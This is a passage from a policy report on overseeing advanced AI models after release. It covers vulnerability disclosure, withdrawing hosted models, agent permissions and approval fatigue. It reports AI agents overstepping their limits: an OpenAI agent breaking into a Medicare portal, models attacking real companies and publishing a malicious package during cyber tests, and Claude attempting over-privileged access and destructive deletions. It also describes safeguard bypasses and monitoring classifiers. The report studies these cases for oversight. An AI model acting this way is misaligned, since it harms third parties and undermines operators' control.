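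Anthropic reported that by 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixing flaws in open-source software went much more slowly, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic's scans had produced 23,019 possible flaws by May. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those the model rated high or critical and found that 91 percent were real. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Yet within about a week of that update, Anthropic said it intended to release Mythos "in the coming weeks", according to TechTarget's *First month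 of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*.

The backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 37,966 findings on 2 November but only 217 fixes, or 0.6 percent. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October statement that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. The company now lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

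The 0.6 percent figure makes the project look worse than it was. Mozilla's fixes to Firefox alone outnumber all the fixes in the ledger, so the ledger must omit much of the partners' work on their own software. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's total. Only two had been used in known attacks. VulnCheck treats that as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but successful private disclosure would also lead to few attacks.

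The figures show that early access helps most when the defender controls the software and has staff to repair it. Companies like Mozilla could act on their findings within weeks. For volunteers, thousands of extra reports can be a burden, and a head start of a few months helps little if they cannot get through the reports. Anthropic has said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repaired software to users.

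### What is known about unauthorised access to Mythos

Because Anthropic had announced what Mythos Preview could do, its plan depended on keeping attackers from using the model. On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group had gained unauthorised access. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* says Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. At that point the company had found no sign that its own systems were compromised.

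Bloomberg reported the other details, as relayed by Fortune (2026). One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the model was hosted from information hackers had earlier taken from another company, Mercor. The group had reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic did not confirm any of this in its statement. The accounts describe people using the hosted model, not copying its weights, so Anthropic should have been able to cut them off once it identified them.

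### Eighty-three days to report a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get private data from another agency's site, it found a way into the Medicare portal. The Australian government learned of the break-in almost three months later, whereas Anthropic had publicly warned about Mythos Preview before releasing it.

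The table uses Australian dates. Most come from documents that the government released in November, as described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The table's entry on the report to the Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, comes from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
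|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the US) | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | Services Australia reads the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | Services Australia reports the breach to the Signals Directorate | 88 |
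| **19 September** | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| **24 September** | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Better monitoring would have shortened this delay. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

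OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia close the hole while OpenAI kept investigating. A statutory reporting deadline could have forced the company to send one.

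The last delay was within the government, where the information took nine days to get from a public inbox to the officials responsible for cyber security and AI. A coordinator like the one O'Brien and colleagues propose would have given OpenAI a clear place to report and would have known which agencies to call.

OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The harm therefore seems to have been limited, but nobody in the Australian government could check that while only OpenAI knew about the breach.

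OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much more quickly, on 21 July, days after it happened. It published a technical report on 26 August, alongside reports from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least two weeks. Detailed public reports help people learn from an incident, but those whose systems are affected need a warning first.

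### The case for open discussion, and the case against

The first disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its own cyber tests two days later, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have started this review. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July, a week after the review began. One model had published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems. Anthropic also searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

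Publicity also lets outsiders check what a company says. VulnCheck could question Project Glasswing's results because Anthropic published a ledger, and Stenberg could say publicly that many of the reports he had received were wrong. Such checks are useful because a company can gain from exaggerating a danger as well as from hiding one. A developer that announces its model is too powerful to release is also advertising the model. VulnCheck suspected that Glasswing was partly marketing because Anthropic offered so little evidence at launch. AISI's tests later confirmed that the model was unusually capable, so the warning had a factual basis even if it also served as marketing.

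People who may be harmed by an unexpected capability also have a claim to know about it. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves, and the customers of other companies had no say. Anthropic may have chosen sensibly, since flaws in widely used software affect almost everyone. But explaining its criteria publicly would let smaller organisations argue that they should have been included.

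The main objection to disclosure is that it helps people who want to misuse the ability. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, told TechTarget that when a company releases a fix for a flaw, attackers get "a complete blueprint" for exploiting it on systems that have not installed the fix. This is a strong reason to delay publishing technical details, but a much weaker reason to hide that the ability exists, because organisations that do not know about it will not hurry to install fixes or limit access to their systems.

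Disclosure may also encourage rivals to build the same ability. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing the risks and safeguards but not the training methods. That will not help if rivals only need to know that the ability is possible. In cybersecurity, however, every leading developer is already training models to write code, so an announcement probably gives them little guidance on where to look. Secrecy might achieve more if a developer discovered a dangerous ability that nobody else had thought to test for.

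The best compromise is usually for the developer to announce early that the capability exists and how serious it is, give the details privately to those who must defend against it, and publish more once they have had time to act. An independent reviewer should see the evidence from the start, so that the developer cannot use the delay to hide an embarrassing finding.

### Does the public have a say?

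People can be told about a decision without having any part in it. Kolt and colleagues' framework gives a role to governments, developers and experts, but not to ordinary citizens. O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to act before the public hears about the capability.

Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, calls for public rules on early access to models with advanced cyber abilities, including who is eligible. Published rules would make it easier to challenge a developer's choices, but they would not give the public a vote on whether to release a model.

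Developers have consulted the public about how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. That year OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Neither project covered whether a company should release a model. OpenAI came closer to a public discussion of a release when it invited debate about GPT-2, but it kept the decision to itself. There seems to be no documented case of a citizens' assembly or similar body changing a decision to release, hold back or withdraw a model.

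A citizens' assembly would be poorly suited to an emergency. Its members, chosen by lot to represent the population, usually hear evidence and deliberate over several weekends, and they could not easily discuss an ability that has to stay secret. They could set some of the rules beforehand, such as how quickly a developer must warn people it has harmed, who should get early access to a dangerous model, and how much risk would justify keeping it from everyone else. These rules would only be advice unless a developer or a government agreed in advance to follow them.

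## Correcting a released model that the developer still hosts

A developer that receives a warning about a hosted model after release still controls the weights, so it can change the model for every customer without touching their computers. The precision and cost of that change depend mostly on what the developer prepared before the warning.

### From one blocked account to a full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the possible changes into five groups. The researchers leave out open-weight models, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

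| Correction | Examples | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on users** | Block suspected abusers, or admit only approved customers | Verified identities and a list of approved customers |
| **Limits on frequency** | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model | A running count of each customer's use |
| **Limits on abilities** | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, or stop customers from training it further | Working filters, and tests that show what they miss |
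| **Limits on uses** | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web access and other tools | Knowledge of what customers do with the model, and contracts that allow a ban |
| **Shutdown** | Withdraw the model, cut power to its servers, or delete it | Fallback systems, contracts that allow withdrawal, and a way to reach dependent customers |

Developers can combine these. They might let outside auditors keep the full model, for example, while everyone else gets a version without tools.

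O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts customers can send per hour. Agents built on the model used to stall a few minutes into each hour, but now they can unexpectedly run continuously. They become popular, and journalists discover that a political group is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, once it has identified the culprits and added safeguards. Restoring the cap removed the new ability because the ability came from raising the cap, not from a change to the model.

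### Preparing, monitoring, responding and recovering

The framework borrows its four stages from computer security. In the first, *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, chooses the findings that will trigger a correction, and decides who may order one. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services could cause harm if they stopped. A fallback may be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. One suggested trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous model.

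Monitoring draws on repeated tests, customer traffic, reports from outsiders and the news. If alarms go off too often, staff learn to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering an output, and a high one for a shutdown.

The *response* begins with containment, which may be as simple as disabling an account. Fixing the cause takes longer because the developer may have to retrain the model and check that the repair has not created new faults. During *recovery*, outside testers should help decide whether the model is fit to return, and the developer should find out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

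Some failures do serious damage before a company can hold a meeting about them. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. In another of the framework's imagined cases, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at night to get more computing power for its own task. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once more than 3 percent of answers draw complaints. By five in the morning the security team has found signs of a hack, and its leader shuts the model down while the chief executive is asleep, as the response plan allows. The company also refuses to use an older model as a fallback until it knows whether that model would do the same.

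An assessment in Tech Policy Press (2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed procedures for incidents after release. Eighteen months later, Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models in one evening.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and gave a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

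At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. That night the company withdrew both models from every customer but left its other models running. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

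Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an administration official told reporters another company had claimed it could bypass the model's safeguards. The administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. The other company was Amazon, and the administration later said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models.

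Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the software flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one result in Amazon's report that went beyond finding flaws, and all eight matched it. The company argued that if governments recalled models over bypasses this narrow, no leading developer could release anything new.

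Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular bypass gave users little they could not get elsewhere, but officials could reasonably fear that a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards pointed to a larger one. Behind those safeguards, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. By 30 June, however, no tester had found a bypass that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether a complete withdrawal was proportionate, because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and the government explained its position mainly through letters and unnamed officials.

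The two sides also had no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon reported would score low on at least the first two. With an agreed scale, both sides would have known which tests to run, though the scale would not have settled whether Anthropic's account was right.

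On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

Fable 5 returned with a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks both requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers instead. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

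However, Anthropic's own evidence indicates that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's report. A user whose request is blocked might therefore get much the same result from the fallback model. The new classifier closes a possible route to abilities that only the newer model has, but it probably does little to stop users from finding those flaws.

### How much the developer knows about its users

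Anthropic could withdraw a model worldwide within hours, but it could not single out the people the June directive covered. Developers can estimate a user's location fairly easily, and OpenAI had earlier blocked access from Italy. But a location check would not have satisfied the directive, because it would have cut off Americans abroad and admitted foreign nationals living in the United States.

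The list of 26 June required less personal information because it named organisations and covered their foreign employees. Anthropic had to know which organisation an account belonged to, but not each person's nationality. This approach was practical for Mythos 5, which had few customers, all of whom Anthropic had chosen. Fable 5 had no such list, and its users had to wait for the controls to end.

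Developers could collect more information through *know-your-customer* checks, the identity checks banks carry out before opening an account. These would make it easier to ban a repeat abuser or keep a hospital connected during an emergency. But they would also require ordinary users to hand over identity documents, and would miss many of the people who use a model indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that their foreign staff might reach the suspended models through internal tools, automated agents or other companies' products. A developer may have checked the company that makes such a product and still know nothing about the product's users. O'Brien and colleagues think reaching those people would require the developer's customers to share data about their own users.

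In a third imagined case, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a hosted one. The developer considers keeping the hosted model available to approved customers, but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Cloud companies can run some checks that developers cannot. They bill customers by chip time, so they already know who is renting unusually large amounts of computing power. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for cases such as a new customer who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months. A cloud company could also shut down a model that a customer is running, even if the developer has no control over that copy.

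Nationality is only a rough guide to who will misuse a model. Filters and monitoring use what users do, which is more relevant, but they also make mistakes. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately adds to these false alarms by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the classifier it added in June flags even more routine coding work. With so many false alarms, passing a blocked request to an older model is much less disruptive than refusing to answer.

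A filter that misses 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of letting through at least one of 100 independent attempts. The developer therefore needs a record of blocked requests, because dozens from one account are a much clearer warning than one. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, and acknowledges that this has hurt its standing with customers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch, the same rule will apply to future models of equal or greater capability, and Anthropic will not train new models on the data.

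### What withdrawal costs

Developers have withdrawn models quickly when little depended on them. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay after 16 hours, when the chatbot had begun to produce abusive messages. In 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither model had been available long enough for many other services to rely on it, and worry that companies will be slower to act once models are part of many products.

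Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, but Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that some business software switches to the newest model automatically. A service can therefore come to depend on a model within days of its release, before anyone has considered what happens if it becomes unavailable. The damage was limited because customers could move to Opus 4.8, though the firm advised them to check first whether the change would break promises to their own clients or require new tests.

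The developer loses revenue while a model is withdrawn, and some customers may switch permanently to a competitor. Contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service add to the pressure to restore the model too soon, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies. They also suggest that AI companies might share the losses through a mutual insurance fund like those that shipowners use, with rules to stop members from abusing it.

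Other losses fall on users. Axios reported that the June suspension weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, who lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. People who use a chatbot every day may also become attached to one model's manner and miss it even if the replacement is just as capable. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers warn safety-critical customers, such as the makers of mental health services, before others, and tell individual subscribers by email or public notice.

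Each additional host makes withdrawal more complicated. Customers could get Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as well as from Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any supplier was still sending requests to the suspended models. If a partner holds the weights, the developer needs a contract requiring the partner to make the developer's corrections. Restoring access can also be slow. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return to its own services, it could say only that the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

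### What withdrawal cannot undo

Withdrawing a model stops new requests but does not affect the answers people already have. If a user has circulated a pathogen design, blocking the account may prevent the user from getting another but will not remove the first from circulation. Anyone who used Fable 5 to find a software flaw before the evening of 12 June still knew about the flaw afterwards. Code that a model wrote stays in other people's programs, and a student model trained on its answers keeps what it learned.

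Agents leave behind more code, running programs and credentials than chatbots do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how people might lose control of AI coding agents inside a developer. Some of the failures it lists begin after someone has ordered an agent to stop. Automated systems may already have picked up the agent's harmful code, programs it started may keep running, and a temporary password may still work after the developer has cancelled the permission behind it.

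Stopping an agent abruptly can also do damage. If it is interrupted while replacing records, it may have deleted the old ones but not yet written the new ones. A safe shutdown needs a way to finish or reverse work in progress, which takes longer to design than an off switch.

### Keeping the way back open

Carlucci and colleagues used a method that engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses, such as losing human control over a company's computer systems. The analyst then identifies *hazards*, conditions that would lead to one of those losses in bad enough circumstances, and reverses each hazard to get a rule for the system's design.

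One of the hazards is a deployment in which other things have come to depend on the AI system so heavily that nobody can safely stop it or return to an earlier version. Turned around, it gives the rule that no technical or operational dependency may prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point. Two more rules cover what happens if such a dependency appears anyway:

1. The company must detect it and restore its ability to shut the system down before the system does any more work that affects safety.
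2. If harm has already occurred, the company must stop the system by other means, such as cutting its network connection or cancelling its passwords, and remove the dependency before using the system again.

The rules were written for a developer's internal agents, but their reasoning applies equally to models that serve customers. If a hospital's emergency service works only with the newest model, switching that model off could harm patients, and the developer will hesitate even when leaving it on is more dangerous. A fallback for the hospital therefore protects the public as well as its patients. A developer could look for such dependencies by warning customers and then moving them to the fallback for an hour on an ordinary day. Any service that failed could be repaired before a real emergency.

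Somebody also needs the authority to order the rollback. Carlucci and colleagues used published safety frameworks, company reports and laws to describe a typical developer. They found a named executive who could approve internal use of a model before a full audit was complete, but no named person with the power to pause or restrict it afterwards. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so publicly. If they have not, staff who discover a dangerous ability will first have to work out who is allowed to act on it.

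## Oversight when the deployer sets the permissions

A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every customer at once, but its customers decide what their agents can access. They supply the passwords, connect the agents to their networks and choose which actions need a person's approval. Two companies can therefore run the same model at very different levels of risk, and the developer may not know which of them has given it permission to delete a customer database.

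### Where an agent's powers come from

| Layer | What it determines | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Which plans and code the agent can produce | The developer |
| **Surrounding software** | Which tools the agent has, what it remembers and how long it runs | The developer, in its own products; otherwise the deployer or another software company |
| **Credentials** | Which accounts and data the agent can use | The deployer |
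| **Network access** | Which other computers the agent can reach | Whoever runs the machine, usually the deployer |
| **Approval rules** | Which actions wait for a person | The deployer, starting from the software's default settings |

A *credential* is a password or digital key that lets the agent into an account or another computer.

A third company often stands between the developer and the deployer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and found that most relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. One of them, HubSpot's Breeze, lets businesses build agents for tasks such as updating customer records. HubSpot's software picks an OpenAI model automatically, and the business decides which actions need approval. Businesses make that decision without being able to inspect the model, and HubSpot can't foresee everything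 they will do with their agents.

Software can enforce an approval rule by blocking an action until someone approves it. A rule that appears only in the model's instructions is much weaker. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with access to a user's email and an instruction to confirm before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, its software condensed the record and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the inbox, and the user could not stop it remotely. A credential that allowed the agent to read messages but not delete them would have prevented this even after the instruction was lost.

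### The same model with a new password

Suppose a shop uses a coding agent to maintain its website. At first the agent works on a copy of the site with invented customers, and it asks before each command. Then the shop's programmer makes two changes:

1. She gets tired of the prompts and switches to automatic approval. A mistaken command now runs before anyone sees it, but it can damage only the copy.
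2. A month later the live site breaks, and she gives the agent the password to the real order database so that it can find the fault. The same mistaken command could now delete thousands of orders.

If she had made only the second change, she would still have had a chance to stop the command. Nobody retrained the model, and it would get the same score as before on any capability test. But the developer tested it with other tools and data, never with this database and no one watching. Even if the developer hosts the model and sees every request, a command to delete a table looks much the same whether the table is a copy or the original.

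Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two near misses of this kind at the company. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control instead. In another session, Claude tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have wiped out training work running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped it both times.

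### How people set permissions in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Many users turned this off as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

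Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction.

Later figures suggest many users were not watching closely. By the summer of 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

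Anthropic knows less about the agents its customers build. For the autonomy study, it sampled 998,481 *tool calls*, single requests by an agent to use a tool, and had Claude classify them. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 percent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, such as finding unknown software flaws.

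The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. Anthropic also cannot reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session, so it may see an agent delete a file without seeing the steps that led to the deletion or the employee who checks the result afterwards.

### Why approving every step fails

Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid testers refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session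 to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as *approval fatigue*.

Human approval added little to the automated check. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the product and published the results itself. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, so programmers may be more careful with their own systems. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence. His main worry is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that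 the agent reads. He would rather keep agents away from any data or tools they could do harm with if an attacker misled them.

Even if people never tired, agents would work too fast for step-by-step approval. If an agent issues a command every 10 seconds and a person needs 15 seconds to check each one, an hour of the agent's work takes 90 minutes to review. Five agents running side by side would produce seven and a half hours of checking for every hour they worked. The agents would have to wait, or the person would stop reading the commands. Vorwerck (2026) makes the same point in *Running auto mode in production* about sessions that last for hours or run in parallel.

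In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans. It blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

People seem to review an agent's work better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of that gap must exist because a plan contains more to disagree with, but it still suggests saving people's attention for decisions that change what an agent can do. The shop's programmer could let ordinary commands run without approval and require a second person's approval before the agent receives any password to the live site.

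### Tests that reached real companies

When two companies set up an agent together, each may assume that the other has dealt with a danger. This happened in 2026 in cyber tests that Irregular, a security company, ran for several AI developers. Irregular's role was much like a deployer's, since it ran the environment where the developers' models worked.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in the three break-ins the company disclosed in July. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret information. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and another company. Neither company noticed, and Claude attacked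 real organisations instead of the fictional ones.

In the most serious case, the model obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another model published a malicious software package, obtained a security company's credentials through it, and used them to get further into that company's systems. When Anthropic published its account, it had made contact with two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

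Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that one fictional company had the same name as a real website, which models from several developers attacked. Irregular had checked the name but missed the match. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and were hard to spot in logs already full of intended attacks. Irregular traces the problem its customers shared to a single scenario. But Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios and had the open connection as their common cause, so changing the name would not have prevented them all.

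Google's Gemini reached three real companies during Irregular's tests in May. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports Google's statement that the model stopped in all three cases. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the environments in an incident Meta disclosed and a separate one involving OpenAI.

Irregular told the developers in late July, but each developer decided when to tell the public. Google was the last to do so, in September, as Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. According to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, Google had made sure the three companies knew, but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done no damage. An earlier statement would have told other users of the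 same contractor what to look for.

Either side could have prevented the attacks on its own. Anthropic wrote the instructions and could have checked whether they were true, while Irregular controlled the network and could have asked what the model had been told about it. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and it now sets requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Irregular plans to agree with its customers on a written record of each test's set-up.

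Stan sees the incidents as a failure in the supply chain for tests rather than in the models. Anthropic at first took a similar view but later changed its mind. When its researchers replayed parts of the case involving Claude Mythos 5 and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. A closed network would have prevented the incidents, but an operator who makes a mistake can't count on the model to notice it and stop.

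Even a correct set-up is not always enough. In one of its own tests, the UK's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and recorded 19 actions that nobody had authorized, according to ComplexDiscovery. AISI found no real-world harm from them.

### Limits that a deployer cannot lift

The most direct remedy is for the developer to forbid certain actions regardless of the deployer's settings. The developer has to enforce these limits where the deployer can't change them, which in practice means on the developer's own servers. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are an example. Anthropic found that they would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, but the classifiers were not running during the tests.

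Claude Code's limits are easier to get around. Its classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, but the user can leave the mode that relies on the classifier or run the command themselves. An employer can set the default mode for its staff and add its own prohibitions, so it can restrict its employees more than Anthropic restricts it.

Enforcing a limit also requires enough information to tell a harmful action from a routine one. Apollo Research attacked the Claude Code classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. The drawback is that the developer's software needs more information about the deployer's business. Limits enforced on the developer's servers have no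 effect once the deployer runs downloaded weights.

### Identifying an agent and cancelling its authority

A website can use an *agent identifier* to recognize which agent is visiting, then refuse it or complain to its operator. This works only if agents send identifiers and websites check them. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published stable identifying details. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, which lets a site confirm where they came from. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

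Some companies have a commercial reason to avoid identifying their agents, because a site that recognises an agent can block it. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, while Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works just like a human one. A signature also shows only which product sent a request, not who asked for the action or whether that person had the right to ask for it.

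Deployers should use *delegated authority*, which means giving an agent its own credential that lists what the agent may do, expires soon and can be cancelled. For example, a shop's programmer could issue a credential that lets an agent read the order database for an hour. If an agent starts copies of itself, each copy should have a separate credential, so that the deployer can cut off a single copy and see which copy did what.

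Ordinary apps have long worked this way through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use part of a person's account without the password. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools that 20 of the 30 agents support, includes an optional scheme based on OAuth. But the service the agent connects to has to offer narrow permissions and check whether a credential is still valid. Carlucci and colleagues warned that a temporary password may keep working after the permission behind it has ended. If nobody rechecks an hour-long credential, an agent that acts once a second could take 3,600 more actions with it.

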